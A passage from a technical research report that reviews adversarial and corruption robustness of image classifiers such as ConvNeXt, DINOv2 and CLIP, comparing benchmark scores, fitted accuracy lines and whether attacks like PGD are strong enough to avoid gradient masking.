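| V2-Large | +8.0 | +4.7 |
| V2-Huge | +6.2 | +1.8 |
| V2-Large with ImageNet-22K | +6.8 | −0.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Large | +16.3 | +12.4 |

The wider baseline is no less reasonable than V1 alone, but it is not clearly better. It mixes two architectures with different recipes, and its raw line overestimates V1-Tiny's UA2 by 2.7 points, which is more than V2-Tiny's residual. Using it raises V2-Large's residual on logit axes from +0.5 to +4.7.

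The three smaller V2 networks are above the line in every version of the fit, so a modest gain from V1 to V2 is plausible. For the network trained on ImageNet-22K, the residual ranges from −11.7 to +6.8 depending on the baseline and axes, so these fits don't show whether it is more or less robust than its clean accuracy predicts. DINOv2 is at least 7 points above the line in every version, so its result depends less on the fit than on whether the attacks worked properly.

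### Size and ImageNet-22K within ConvNeXt-V2

Comparing V2 networks only with each other avoids differences between generations. Base has about three times as many parameters as Tiny, and its UA2 was 5.1 points higher. Large has slightly more than twice as many as Base, and its UA2 was 4.2 points higher, so each doubling in size added 3 to 4 points. Huge is larger again, and its clean accuracy was half a point higher than Large's, but its UA2 was 1.4 points lower. Kaufmann and colleagues report that scale improves performance on the core attacks, with diminishing returns.

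The paper is inconsistent about which network scored 19.1%. The comparison by size gives that score to Large, but the discussion gives it to Huge, which has 17.7% in the main results. Huge's scores on the eight attacks average 17.7%, which supports the main results. If the paper had swapped the two networks' scores by mistake, UA2 would rise with every increase in size, though only by 1.4 points from Large to Huge.

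Adding ImageNet-22K to V2-Large's training tests the effect of more data at a fixed model size. It raised clean accuracy from 85.8% to 87.3%, but UA2 only from 19.1% to 19.2%. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* describes training V1 on the full ImageNet-22K for 90 epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K for 30.

At the V1 line's rate of 2.55 points of UA2 per point of clean accuracy, the extra 1.5 points of clean accuracy should have added 3.8 points of UA2. The shortfall is similar when measured against the V2 networks' own trend. A line fitted to the raw scores of Tiny, Base and Large predicts 23.4% for the ImageNet-22K version, 4.2 points too high. Adding Huge to the baseline reduces the shortfall to 2.4 points. On logit axes, the two shortfalls are 7.8 and 4.5 points. These lines also rest on only three or four networks and extrapolate by at least one point of clean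 accuracy, but the network scores below all four predictions.

Even if Large's true score without ImageNet-22K were 17.7%, the extra data would have added 1.5 points of UA2, less than the predicted 3.8. For this one network, pretraining on ImageNet-22K looks more useful for clean accuracy than for resisting the core attacks. The best follow-up would test several sizes of V1 with and without ImageNet-22K, which would avoid both the masked pretraining and the new layer. The published tables include no V1 network pretrained on ImageNet-22K.

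### A check on 326 models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a much larger set of networks on two ordinary attacks, FGSM and PGD. They divided the geometric mean of each network's accuracies under the two attacks by its clean accuracy. This measure is a ratio rather than a residual from a fitted line, and the attacks change pixels directly instead of adding snow or warping the picture. But the comparisons use matched groups of networks, so they are a useful check on the ConvNeXt results.

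| Comparison | Average clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack, divided by clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K | 82 → 84 | 14 → 15 |
| Transformers, ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K | 81 → 84 | 21 → 17 |
| Supervised to self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 81 → 84 | 16 → 24 |
| Supervised to self-supervised, with only a linear classifier fitted | 81 → 75 | 20 → 10 |
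| Supervised to vision-language, such as CLIP | 81 → 74 | 18 → 10 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised clean accuracy for both architectures. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy changed little for the convolutional networks but fell for the Transformers. Multiplying the Transformers' average ratio by their average clean accuracy gives an accuracy under attack of about 17% without ImageNet-21K and 14% with it, so the drop in the ratio is not just a result of dividing by a higher clean accuracy. The evidence for a drop is weak, though (p-value between 0.1 and 0.2).

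Self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning raised the ratio from 16% to 24%, as one might expect from the ConvNeXt-V2 scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that larger pretraining datasets probably contributed to the self-supervised networks' general improvement, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the training method. When developers fitted only a linear classifier to self-supervised features, the ratio was half that of the supervised networks, so pretraining alone does not determine a network's robustness.

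The results for CLIP depend on the model. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 both have 76% clean accuracy, but CLIP's ratio is 32% and ResNet-50's is 3%, which means roughly 24% accuracy under attack compared with 2%. The vision-language models as a group did worse than comparable supervised networks, so CLIP ViT-L/14's good result isn't representative of the effect of training on captions.

Training recipes can have a larger effect than any of these kinds of pretraining. In the same tests, networks with ordinary supervised training had an average ratio of 12%, while the same architectures reached 47% with a 600-epoch recipe that used different loss functions and data augmentation. Adversarially trained networks averaged 52% in a separate comparison. It would be surprising if a recipe without adversarial training protected networks almost as well, and the attacks may instead have worked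 badly on those networks. Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall.

### Newer models

There appear to be no published ImageNet-UA results for DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. Siméoni and colleagues fitted a classifier on ImageNet and found that DINOv3 was the most robust of the compared models to the noise, blur and other corruptions in ImageNet-C. On the difficult images in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it beat SigLIP 2 and came close behind Perception Encoder. These test sets use the same images for every model, so the results don't show how DINOv3 would do against snow or warping that PGD had optimized to fool it.

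The 2025 comparison by Zimmerli and colleagues did not use the ImageNet-UA attacks either. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses the core attacks for a different purpose, applying them to networks that learn to resist one attack after another. A network trained only against the Gabor attack scored 92.4% under that attack but 2.1% under the JPEG attack. Adding regularization to its training raised the network's average over twelve attacks from 16.6% to 32.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.1% to 91.8%.

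## Checking that the attacks are strong enough

DINOv2's ImageNet-UA score is at least 7 points above what its clean accuracy predicts, but part of that gap could exist because PGD failed to find some of the model's errors. Gradient masking is a common cause of such failures. It occurs when the model's gradients vanish or point the wrong way even though errors exist within the distortion budget. Developers can introduce it unintentionally.

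### How PGD fails

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the right label y. It computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits, written z. The gradient of the loss is:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the wrong labels i

Suppose a classifier gives the right label a logit of 10 and two wrong labels 5 and 0, so that p_y is 99.3%. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the logits become 1,000, 500 and 0, and a computer working at ordinary precision rounds the wrong labels' probabilities to exactly zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD does not change the pixels. A tiny but nonzero gradient would not weaken the attack under an L∞ limit, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

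Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defense, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

Gradients can also be misleading without vanishing everywhere. Label smoothing trains a network to give the right label a probability somewhat below 100% and split the rest among the wrong ones. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that this can mask gradients close to the training images, making the network seem more robust than it is.

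An attack's strength also depends on its step size. If the steps are too large, the search jumps back and forth across the best point, and if they are too small, it runs out of steps before reaching it. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD with a fixed step size levels off early, except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results in the end. Using many steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong. A search from a single random start can also end at a local peak of the loss where the classifier's label is still right, when another start would have led to an error.

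### What AutoAttack changes

Croce and Hein's remedy for the step size is Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts the step as it goes:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, and keep some momentum from the previous move.
2. Check progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
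4. After halving, go back to the best image so far and continue from there.

They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the logits 10, 5 and 0, this is −(10 − 5) / (10 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 still gives −0.5, so inflating them no longer hides the gradient. A targeted version pushes the image toward one chosen wrong label at a time.

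AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy, then targeted APGD with nine wrong labels, then two other kinds of attack, one of which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

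### DINOv2 under a stronger attack

Kaufmann and colleagues noticed that DINOv2 did surprisingly well under L∞ PGD for a model without adversarial training, and attacked it again with AutoAttack's two APGD attacks. The table compares its ImageNet accuracy (in percent) with that of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 8/255.

| Model and ε | PGD | APGD with cross-entropy | Targeted APGD added |
|---|---|---|---|
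| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Large, 2/255 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Large, 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Large, 8/255 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The PGD results were already a sign that the attack on DINOv2 may have been too weak. When ε rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell by almost half, while DINOv2's fell by only 2.3 points. Even a network that really resisted small distortions would do much worse against distortions four times as large.

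At 4/255, APGD with the same cross-entropy loss removed 14.5 of DINOv2's 15.3 points, so PGD's weakness on ImageNet came mostly from how it searched. Its step size was about a quarter of ε. In Croce and Hein's comparison on defended networks, a quarter of ε with momentum was most often the best fixed step. A setting that suits adversarially trained networks can evidently fail on DINOv2.

The choice of loss mattered more on ImageNet-100. At 4/255, DINOv2 ViT-Large scored 39.7% under PGD, 17.3% under APGD with cross-entropy, and zero once Kaufmann and colleagues added the targeted attack. Switching to an automatic step size alone would therefore still have missed nearly half of the images that PGD missed. At 8/255, PGD ranked the two models in the wrong order. DINOv2 scored 37.7% under PGD but zero under the full test, while the ResNet-50 scored 15.7% and 13.6%.

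Later work also finds that DINOv2 has little resistance to small pixel changes. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that the smallest DINOv2 model handles blur, JPEG compression and similar distortions well, but that plain PGD ruins its performance on every measure. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) covers all eight released DINOv2 backbones and calls the model "extremely vulnerable even to task-agnostic adversarial attacks", which do not target any particular classifier. Both papers used PGD, so whether PGD works on DINOv2 seems to depend on the classifier and loss it attacks through.

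### What follows for UA2

The core attacks of ImageNet-UA also use PGD with a fixed step, so DINOv2's leading UA2 score may be too high. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated only the L∞ attack, which is not part of UA2, and we can't infer from the collapse of that score how far the others would fall. A pixel attack can spread tiny changes over the whole image, while an attack such as Wood has much less freedom because it can only adjust the settings of its effect.

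JPEG is the core attack most like an ordinary pixel attack. DINOv2's 14.3% accuracy under it looks doubtful, because the other networks without adversarial training in the main results scored at or near zero. If DINOv2's true accuracy under JPEG were also zero, its UA2 would fall from 27.7% to 25.9%, about the same as the adversarially trained ViT-Base's 25.8%.

That loss alone would not bring DINOv2 down to its predicted UA2. Its UA2 would have to fall by about a quarter to reach the 20.6% predicted by the fit least favorable to it, and by nearly 60% to reach the prediction from the most favorable fit. A fair test would also repeat the attacks on the baseline networks, since a stronger search might lower their scores and therefore the prediction.

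### CLIP and other encoders

The comparison of 326 models by Hesse and colleagues shows how much a stronger attack can change the conclusion about pretraining. Their main test used PGD with only 10 steps at 8/255. As they describe it, each step is as large as ε itself, which is very coarse. An appendix repeats the comparison with AutoAttack. Each cell gives the average robustness score in percent before and after the change in training.

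| Change in training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K | 14 → 15 | 3 → 4 |
| Transformers, ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K | 21 → 17 | 9 → 5 |
| Supervised to self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 16 → 24 | 7 → 7 |
| Supervised to vision-language | 18 → 10 | 9 → 1 |
| Ordinary recipe to 600-epoch recipe | 12 → 47 | 3 → 5 |
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 12 → 52 | 4 → 68 |

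Under AutoAttack, the advantage of self-supervised pretraining disappears, and the 600-epoch recipe, which had seemed to protect networks almost as well as adversarial training, keeps only 5%. The drop for Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K remains and has somewhat stronger statistical support than before. Adversarially trained networks score higher under AutoAttack. A stronger attack could not raise their scores at the same ε, so the AutoAttack runs probably used a smaller ε. If so, the other networks lost most of their apparent robustness even though the permitted changes were smaller.

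Hesse and colleagues kept the weaker test for their main results because AutoAttack left nearly all networks without adversarial training scoring below 10%. They also cite criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that it is sensitive to image resolution. Scores that low are hard to compare with clean accuracy, but a weaker attack is a poor solution because it may miss adversarial examples more often on some models than on others. A strong attack at a smaller ε would separate the models without that bias.

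CLIP's results are uneven. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 61.4% accuracy on eight clean datasets but scored 0.0% on each under 100-step PGD at 4/255. In Hesse and colleagues' main test, OpenAI's larger CLIP ViT-L/14 kept 32% of its clean accuracy. A ViT-L/14 trained in the same way on LAION-2B, a much larger dataset, had almost the same clean accuracy but kept only 1% of it. Either the difference in training data caused this gap or PGD failed on OpenAI's model. Running AutoAttack on both models would show which.

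Averaging over many attacks does not solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one, all trained on ImageNet-1K images. The best self-supervised network averaged 40.5% accuracy across the attacks, and the supervised network averaged 34.5%. Such a high average for an ordinary ResNet-50 suggests that many of the attacks were mild. The self-supervised networks' lead might disappear if an image counted as correct only when the network classified it correctly under every attack.

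### The checks, in order

1. Loss and accuracy against steps. Plot both for each model and attack, and add steps until accuracy stops falling. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) does this for PGD, comparing the loss after fewer steps with the loss after 200. Kaufmann and colleagues show that more optimization lowers accuracy on average across their models, but the average could hide a single model on which the search stalled. Their Snow attack deserves a longer run. It takes 100 steps of size 0.1, and if that is the length of each L2 step, the search can travel at most 10 units, while the medium limit is 15. They did choose the step sizes by extensive trials, so this setting presumably worked well on the networks they tuned it on.

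2. Larger ε. Accuracy should keep falling toward zero. If DINOv2's accuracy under Wood or Kaleidoscope barely changed between the low and high strengths of ImageNet-UA, the search would be the first suspect.

3. Restarts. Run the attack from several random starts and count an image only if the model gets it right every time. The tiny variation in UA2 across five seeds does not make this unnecessary, because different starts may fool the model on different images even when the averages match. Kaufmann and colleagues also measured that variation on two ResNet-50s, not on DINOv2.

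4. Other losses. Use targeted DLR as well as cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by 10 or 100 is a cheap extra test, since any fall in accuracy shows that the original loss was saturated. Then take the worst result for each image over all the attacks, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* does with PGD and three other predictions.

5. An automatic step size for the effect's settings. AutoAttack is built for Lp limits on pixels, so it cannot test Snow or Wood directly. But the limits on the effects' settings are Lp norms too, so a tester can keep the effect and replace PGD's update with APGD's. There appear to be no published results of this kind for DINOv2, and they would do more than any other check to settle whether its UA2 is right.

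6. Transfer from other models. Optimize the images against one model and show them to another. If they fool the second model more often than images optimized against it directly, the direct search has failed.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran transfer tests on four networks with 1,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ViT-Small, which had a clean accuracy of 78.5% on these images. The transferred images come from an adversarially trained Swin-Small, which produced the most damaging images on average for all three ordinary networks.

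| Attack | Random settings (%) | Transferred from Swin (%) | Optimized directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 78.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 70.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| Wood | 70.2 | 68.2 | 12.7 |
| Glitch | 65.4 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| Kaleidoscope | 47.7 | 47.1 | 4.7 |
| Pixel | 77.3 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| Snow | 78.6 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| Gabor | 66.1 | 62.7 | 23.1 |
| Average | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.5 |

Direct optimization was by far the strongest on every attack, so the test gives no sign of masking in this network. Transferred Glitch or Snow images would be a useful check for DINOv2, because these attacks transfer well between models. Transferred Wood and Kaleidoscope images did hardly more damage than random ones, and the same was true for the other three networks. But DINOv2's largest leads over ConvNeXt-V2-Huge are on these two attacks, where passing a transfer test would be only weak evidence against masking.

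The scores in the transfer tests do not always match the main results. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 13.2% under direct attack in the transfer tests but 1.6% in the main results, and Kaufmann and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is therefore safer to compare columns within the transfer tests than to rely on the absolute scores.

One reason testers skip such checks is the computing time they take. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), running AutoAttack on 1,000 images for a single large Swin took 5.4 hours on one H100 processor. The paper proposes a measure that needs one gradient per image and no attack, but it agreed with attack-based rankings on only about 84% of model pairs, so it is better suited to choosing which models to test than to measuring a gain of a few points. A small sample is often enough to show that an attack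 has missed adversarial examples. On 100 ImageNet images, DINOv2 would have classified about 15 correctly under PGD at 4/255 and none under targeted APGD.

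## Evidence from altered images that do not depend on the model

A test set of images altered in advance avoids the main doubt about DINOv2's ImageNet-UA score. Every classifier gets the same images, so neither misleading gradients nor an attack search that stops too early can raise its score. But the images aren't designed to exploit the tested model's own weaknesses, so good results are evidence that pretraining helps with strange-looking images, which is only part of resisting an attack.

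### Google's obfuscation benchmark

The 22 obfuscations that Stimberg and colleagues designed include halftone dots, swirls, repeated text, and repainting in the style of a classical picture. The settings of each effect vary at random from image to image within a fixed range. Developers may train on 19 of the obfuscations, and the benchmark holds out the other three:

- ColorPatternOverlay turns the image gray and covers it with one of nine patterns in one of nine colors.
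- LowContrastTriangles divides the image into three areas with triangles and lowers the contrast by a different amount in each.
- PerspectiveComposition places the image inside one of 14 photographs, for example on the screen of a phone or in a window.

The best of the 38 models, a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, reached 61.9% on the main score, which is the worst case over these three. Some images are probably unrecognizable, but higher scores are possible. The score rises to 80.4% if an image counts as correct when either this model or the largest CLIP model gets it right.

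Training on the other 19 obfuscations helps little. A ResNet-50 trained on all of them scored above 80% on each, but only 5.4% on the held-out three together. In a separate experiment, Stimberg and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against L∞ attacks. Its held-out score fell from 3.4% to 1.5%, although its accuracy under one of the other obfuscations, a wavy color warp, rose from 44.1% to 73.7%. On ImageNet-UA, by contrast, adversarially trained networks are among the best, so the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

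### The network behind the strengths

Stimberg and colleagues tuned the obfuscation strengths on a pretrained ResNet from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large ResNets. This network has 152 layers, each four times the usual width. For each obfuscation, they searched a grid of settings for the ones that gave the network its lowest accuracy. They then looked at 50 sample images and moved to milder settings if more than two were unrecognizable.

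Within the BiT family, this tuning biases comparisons against pretraining, because the settings target a pretrained network. If pretrained BiTs still score higher, the result is more convincing. Between families, the tuning favors models other than BiT. ConvNeXt-Tiny, trained only on ImageNet-1K, scored 23.5% on the held-out three, while the much larger pretrained BiT scored 22.7%. Some of that gap may come from the tuning.

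The choice of the three held-out obfuscations adds a second bias. Stimberg and colleagues picked them partly because they were among the hardest for several families. When they later computed the score for all 1,540 possible sets of three from the 22 obfuscations, their set was among the hardest for every family except CLIP, for which PerspectiveComposition is fairly easy. The held-out scores therefore overstate CLIP's robustness relative to the other families.

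### Does ImageNet-21K help?

The appendix has three families of networks that can be compared with and without ImageNet-21K. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent without ImageNet-21K and then with it. Stimberg and colleagues trained the ViT-B/16 themselves, using the same architecture and recipe both times. The number after the slash is the width of each patch in pixels.

| Network | Color pattern | Triangles | Perspective | All three |
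|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50x1 | 45.9 → 57.8 | 26.2 → 29.0 | 38.0 → 37.6 | 8.3 → 10.6 |
| BiT ResNet-101x3 | 43.0 → 65.3 | 30.7 → 50.0 | 43.3 → 48.4 | 11.1 → 22.6 |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 43.4 → 64.7 | 24.9 → 50.0 | 44.6 → 48.9 | 8.9 → 22.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 73.5 → 76.7 | 68.6 → 65.2 | 64.9 → 64.7 | 42.2 → 40.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 76.3 → 81.4 | 71.3 → 67.1 | 67.6 → 70.7 | 46.3 → 47.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5 → 62.2 | 63.7 → 63.8 | 64.6 → 63.4 | 30.7 → 32.4 |

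The BiT networks gain a lot from pretraining. Across five sizes and 22 obfuscations, the pretrained network is ahead in 105 of 110 comparisons, though Stimberg and colleagues describe an improvement on all obfuscations. The gain on the three held-out obfuscations grows from 2.3 points for the smallest BiT to 13.8 for the largest.

The other two families gained almost nothing. The ViT's accuracy rose under 12 of the 22 obfuscations, fell under nine, and changed by 0.4 points on average. Its 1.7-point gain on the held-out score may be noise. Stimberg and colleagues don't report how much the ViT's results varied across repeated runs, but for ResNet-50s the standard deviation across five seeds was between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

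They suggest that pretraining has a strong effect only when a network's accuracy is low to begin with. The table fits that explanation, but the ViT's training recipe also included heavy augmentation, which may already have provided some of the benefit of extra images. For example, adding MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, to an ordinary ResNet-50's training raised accuracy under repeated text from 11.8% to 61.5% and the held-out score from 2.0% to 8.7%, without any new photographs. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the ViT comparison with light augmentation.

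The paper also attributes part of the lead of ConvNeXts and ViTs over older networks to ImageNet-21K pretraining, which it says they all had. But its appendix lists four ConvNeXts without this pretraining, and all four beat every BiT. Their lead over the BiTs needs another explanation, such as architecture, training recipe or how the strengths of the image alterations were tuned.

### Setting the scores against clean accuracy

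Stimberg and colleagues plot the held-out score against ordinary ImageNet accuracy and find a clear correlation, but they do not list the ImageNet accuracies. Their appendix gives clean accuracies only for the 16 groups, which are a poor substitute. Nearly all the networks other than CLIP score between 96% and 99% on these groups, so tiny differences matter. Three of the groups contain only 50 validation images each, and because every group counts equally, misclassifying one image in any of these three lowers the average by 0.125 points.

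Networks with practically the same clean accuracy on this scale can have very different held-out scores:

| Network | ImageNet-21K | Clean, 16 groups (%) | All three held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | No | 97.9 | 5.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | Yes | 98.0 | 14.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101x3 | Yes | 97.9 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 98.0 | 30.7 |

The highest and the lowest of these four both learned only from ImageNet-1K, so pretraining explains little of the spread.

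A fitted line does no better, and its residuals are not worth interpreting. The appendix has 18 suitable baseline networks trained only on unaltered ImageNet-1K images: five BiTs, four ConvNeXts, eight ResNet-50s with different augmentations and the ViT-B/16. A line newly fitted to them on logit axes has an R² of only 0.42, and where it predicts 30%, a typical network could score from 15% to 51%. ConvNeXt-Large is 16 points above the line without ImageNet-21K and 8 points below it with ImageNet-21K, but this reversal comes almost entirely from a rise of half a point in clean accuracy, the equivalent of four photographs in the smallest groups.

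The ConvNeXts allow a better attempt because Kaufmann and colleagues published clean 1,000-class accuracies for three of them: 82.1% for Tiny, 83.8% for Base and 84.3% for Large. Without ImageNet-21K pretraining, their held-out scores are 23.5%, 42.2% and 46.3%. A line fitted to these raw percentages rises by 10.5 points for each point of clean accuracy. If pretraining raised the clean accuracy of Base and Large by 1.5 points, as it did for the second-generation ConvNeXt-Large on ImageNet-UA, the line would predict held-out scores of 57% and 63%. The pretrained versions scored 40.2% and 47.2%, which is 17 and 15 points lower. With a line fitted on logit axes, the shortfalls are 20 and 19 points.

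The exact sizes are unreliable because the line was fitted to three networks and the predictions extrapolate beyond them. But the direction is the same as for the second-generation ConvNeXt-Large under optimized attacks, and misleading gradients can't be the cause here.

The same calculation also makes the BiT result less impressive. If BiT networks followed the ConvNeXt line on logit axes, a rise in clean accuracy of about 2.5 points from 80% would be enough to explain their largest gain, from 8.9% to 22.7%. Hesse and colleagues found that clean accuracy was about 2 points higher on average in convolutional networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The BiT networks may therefore have improved only as much as their clean accuracy predicts, but the ConvNeXt line can't establish that because it comes from a different family of networks.

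### Zero-shot CLIP on the obfuscations

Stimberg and colleagues write that zero-shot CLIP was slightly worse than the corresponding trained network on obfuscations such as ColorPatternOverlay and LowContrastTriangles, but better on PerspectiveComposition. The detailed results are less uniform than this summary. The next table compares CLIP with ViTs of the same size and patch width that were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The averages over all 22 obfuscations were calculated for this report.

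| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color pattern | 60.5 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 69.0 |
| Triangles | 37.4 | 39.4 | 70.1 | 52.5 |
| Perspective | 43.4 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 75.5 |
| All three | 14.4 | 24.2 | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| Average of all 22 | 66.4 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 73.7 |
| Repeated text | 78.3 | 38.2 | 89.4 | 48.7 |

CLIP is slightly ahead on the first two obfuscations with large patches but well behind with smaller ones, by 18 points on the triangles. CLIP ViT-B/32 beats its counterpart by 10 points on the three held-out obfuscations but loses by 2 on the average of all 22, which is expected if the held-out selection favors CLIP. CLIP does by far its worst on repeated text, presumably because a model trained to match pictures with captions also learns to read.

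Subtracting a prediction based on clean accuracy may be misleading for CLIP, whose clean accuracy on the 16 groups is lower than that of every other network. The largest CLIP, ViT-L/14, has a clean accuracy of 88.0%, from which the line through the 18 baseline networks predicts a held-out score of 0.3%. Its actual score is 55.5%, which would amount to 55 points of effective robustness.

That figure is almost certainly an artifact of the scoring. If every image counts equally, instead of every group, this CLIP model gets 56.6% of the clean images right, and it does better than that under 16 of the 22 obfuscations. Alterations designed to hide an object should not make it easier to recognize. The more likely cause is the rule for combining classes. A group's score is the average probability of its member classes, and the dog group has 109 of them. If a classifier gives dogs a total probability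 of 90%, the dog group scores about 0.8%, and the airplane group, which has only one class, scores higher with a probability of 1%. A classifier that puts nearly all its probability on one class rarely has this problem, but zero-shot CLIP may spread its probability more evenly. Stimberg and colleagues suspect that CLIP does badly on one of the biggest groups. Adding the probabilities within each group, or using the group of the top-scoring class, would show how much of the loss is real. Until someone does this, the benchmark can't be used to calculate a residual for CLIP.

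### CLIP against supervised networks in 2024

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested six CLIP models on seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and 11 kinds of attack, and compared four of the models with supervised networks of the same architecture. They conclude that CLIP is much less robust than the supervised networks except on natural shifts. On the synthetic shifts and attacks, CLIP's accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average.

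That average does not answer the question of robustness beyond clean accuracy. On unaltered images, the four CLIP models are already about 15.6 points behind their counterparts, so the gap narrows, on average, when the images change. The individual tests differ widely:

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 68.4 |
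| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather) | 39.2 | 26.7 | 60.1 | 43.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 20.2 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 25.8 |
| Wrong label written on the image | 68.7 | 22.6 | 80.1 | 45.6 |
| Attack transferred from a ResNet-152 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 79.3 | 62.6 |
| Black-box attack (NES) | 57.9 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 42.8 |

Another table in the paper gives CLIP ViT-B/16 a clean accuracy of 66.9%. The supervised ViT-B/16 may have been pretrained on data beyond ImageNet-1K, because its 84.2% accuracy is higher than the 82.5% that He and colleagues report for a larger ViT trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K. If so, part of this comparison is between two kinds of large-scale pretraining.

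ImageNet-C contains 15 ordinary corruptions at five strengths. CLIP is less accurate on it than the supervised networks, but it is also less accurate on clean images. All six CLIP models score 9 to 19 points higher than predicted by a logit line fitted to the four supervised networks. This is another new calculation, and it is fragile because every CLIP model has lower clean accuracy than any of the supervised networks, and because the line's slope of 1.5 partly reflects the difference between ResNets and ViTs. Reducing the slope to 1, while keeping the line centered on the same four networks, shrinks the residuals to between −0.2 and +10.4 points. The two CLIP ViTs are then still 9 to 10 points above the line, while CLIP ResNet-50 is on it. So on this test, the claim that CLIP is less robust holds for its accuracy but probably not for its effective robustness.

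CLIP loses far more accuracy than its counterparts when the name of a wrong class is written on the image. Wang and colleagues picked a wrong class at random for each ImageNet validation image and wrote its name in eight places. Accuracy fell from its clean level by 4 points for the supervised ViT-B/16 and by 23 points for CLIP ViT-B/16. CLIP ViT-B/16 gave the written class as its answer for a quarter of the images, compared with 0.02% for the supervised network. This matches CLIP's weakness to repeated text in the obfuscation benchmark. Training on captions evidently made CLIP vulnerable to written text, and its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this vulnerability.

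The transferred attack also uses fixed images, which Wang and colleagues optimized against a supervised ResNet-152. CLIP ResNet-50 is more accurate on them than the ordinary ResNet-50, although its clean accuracy is 16 points lower. This isn't strong evidence of robustness, because images made to fool one supervised ResNet probably transfer better to another than to a CLIP model, which is trained differently. The two ViTs, which resemble the ResNet-152 less, each lose only about 5 or 6 points.

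NES does adapt to the tested model, but it estimates the gradient from the model's output scores instead of computing it. It lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by about 26 points and that of the supervised network by 9. However, NES ran for at most 20 steps, and an iterative white-box attack with the same limit of 8/255 left both networks below 1% accuracy. CLIP's larger drop may therefore reflect how quickly an attack succeeds more than whether it can succeed.

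### When the training data contains the test

A fixed test has its own weakness, because the pretraining data may include the same photographs or other photographs with the same kind of alteration.

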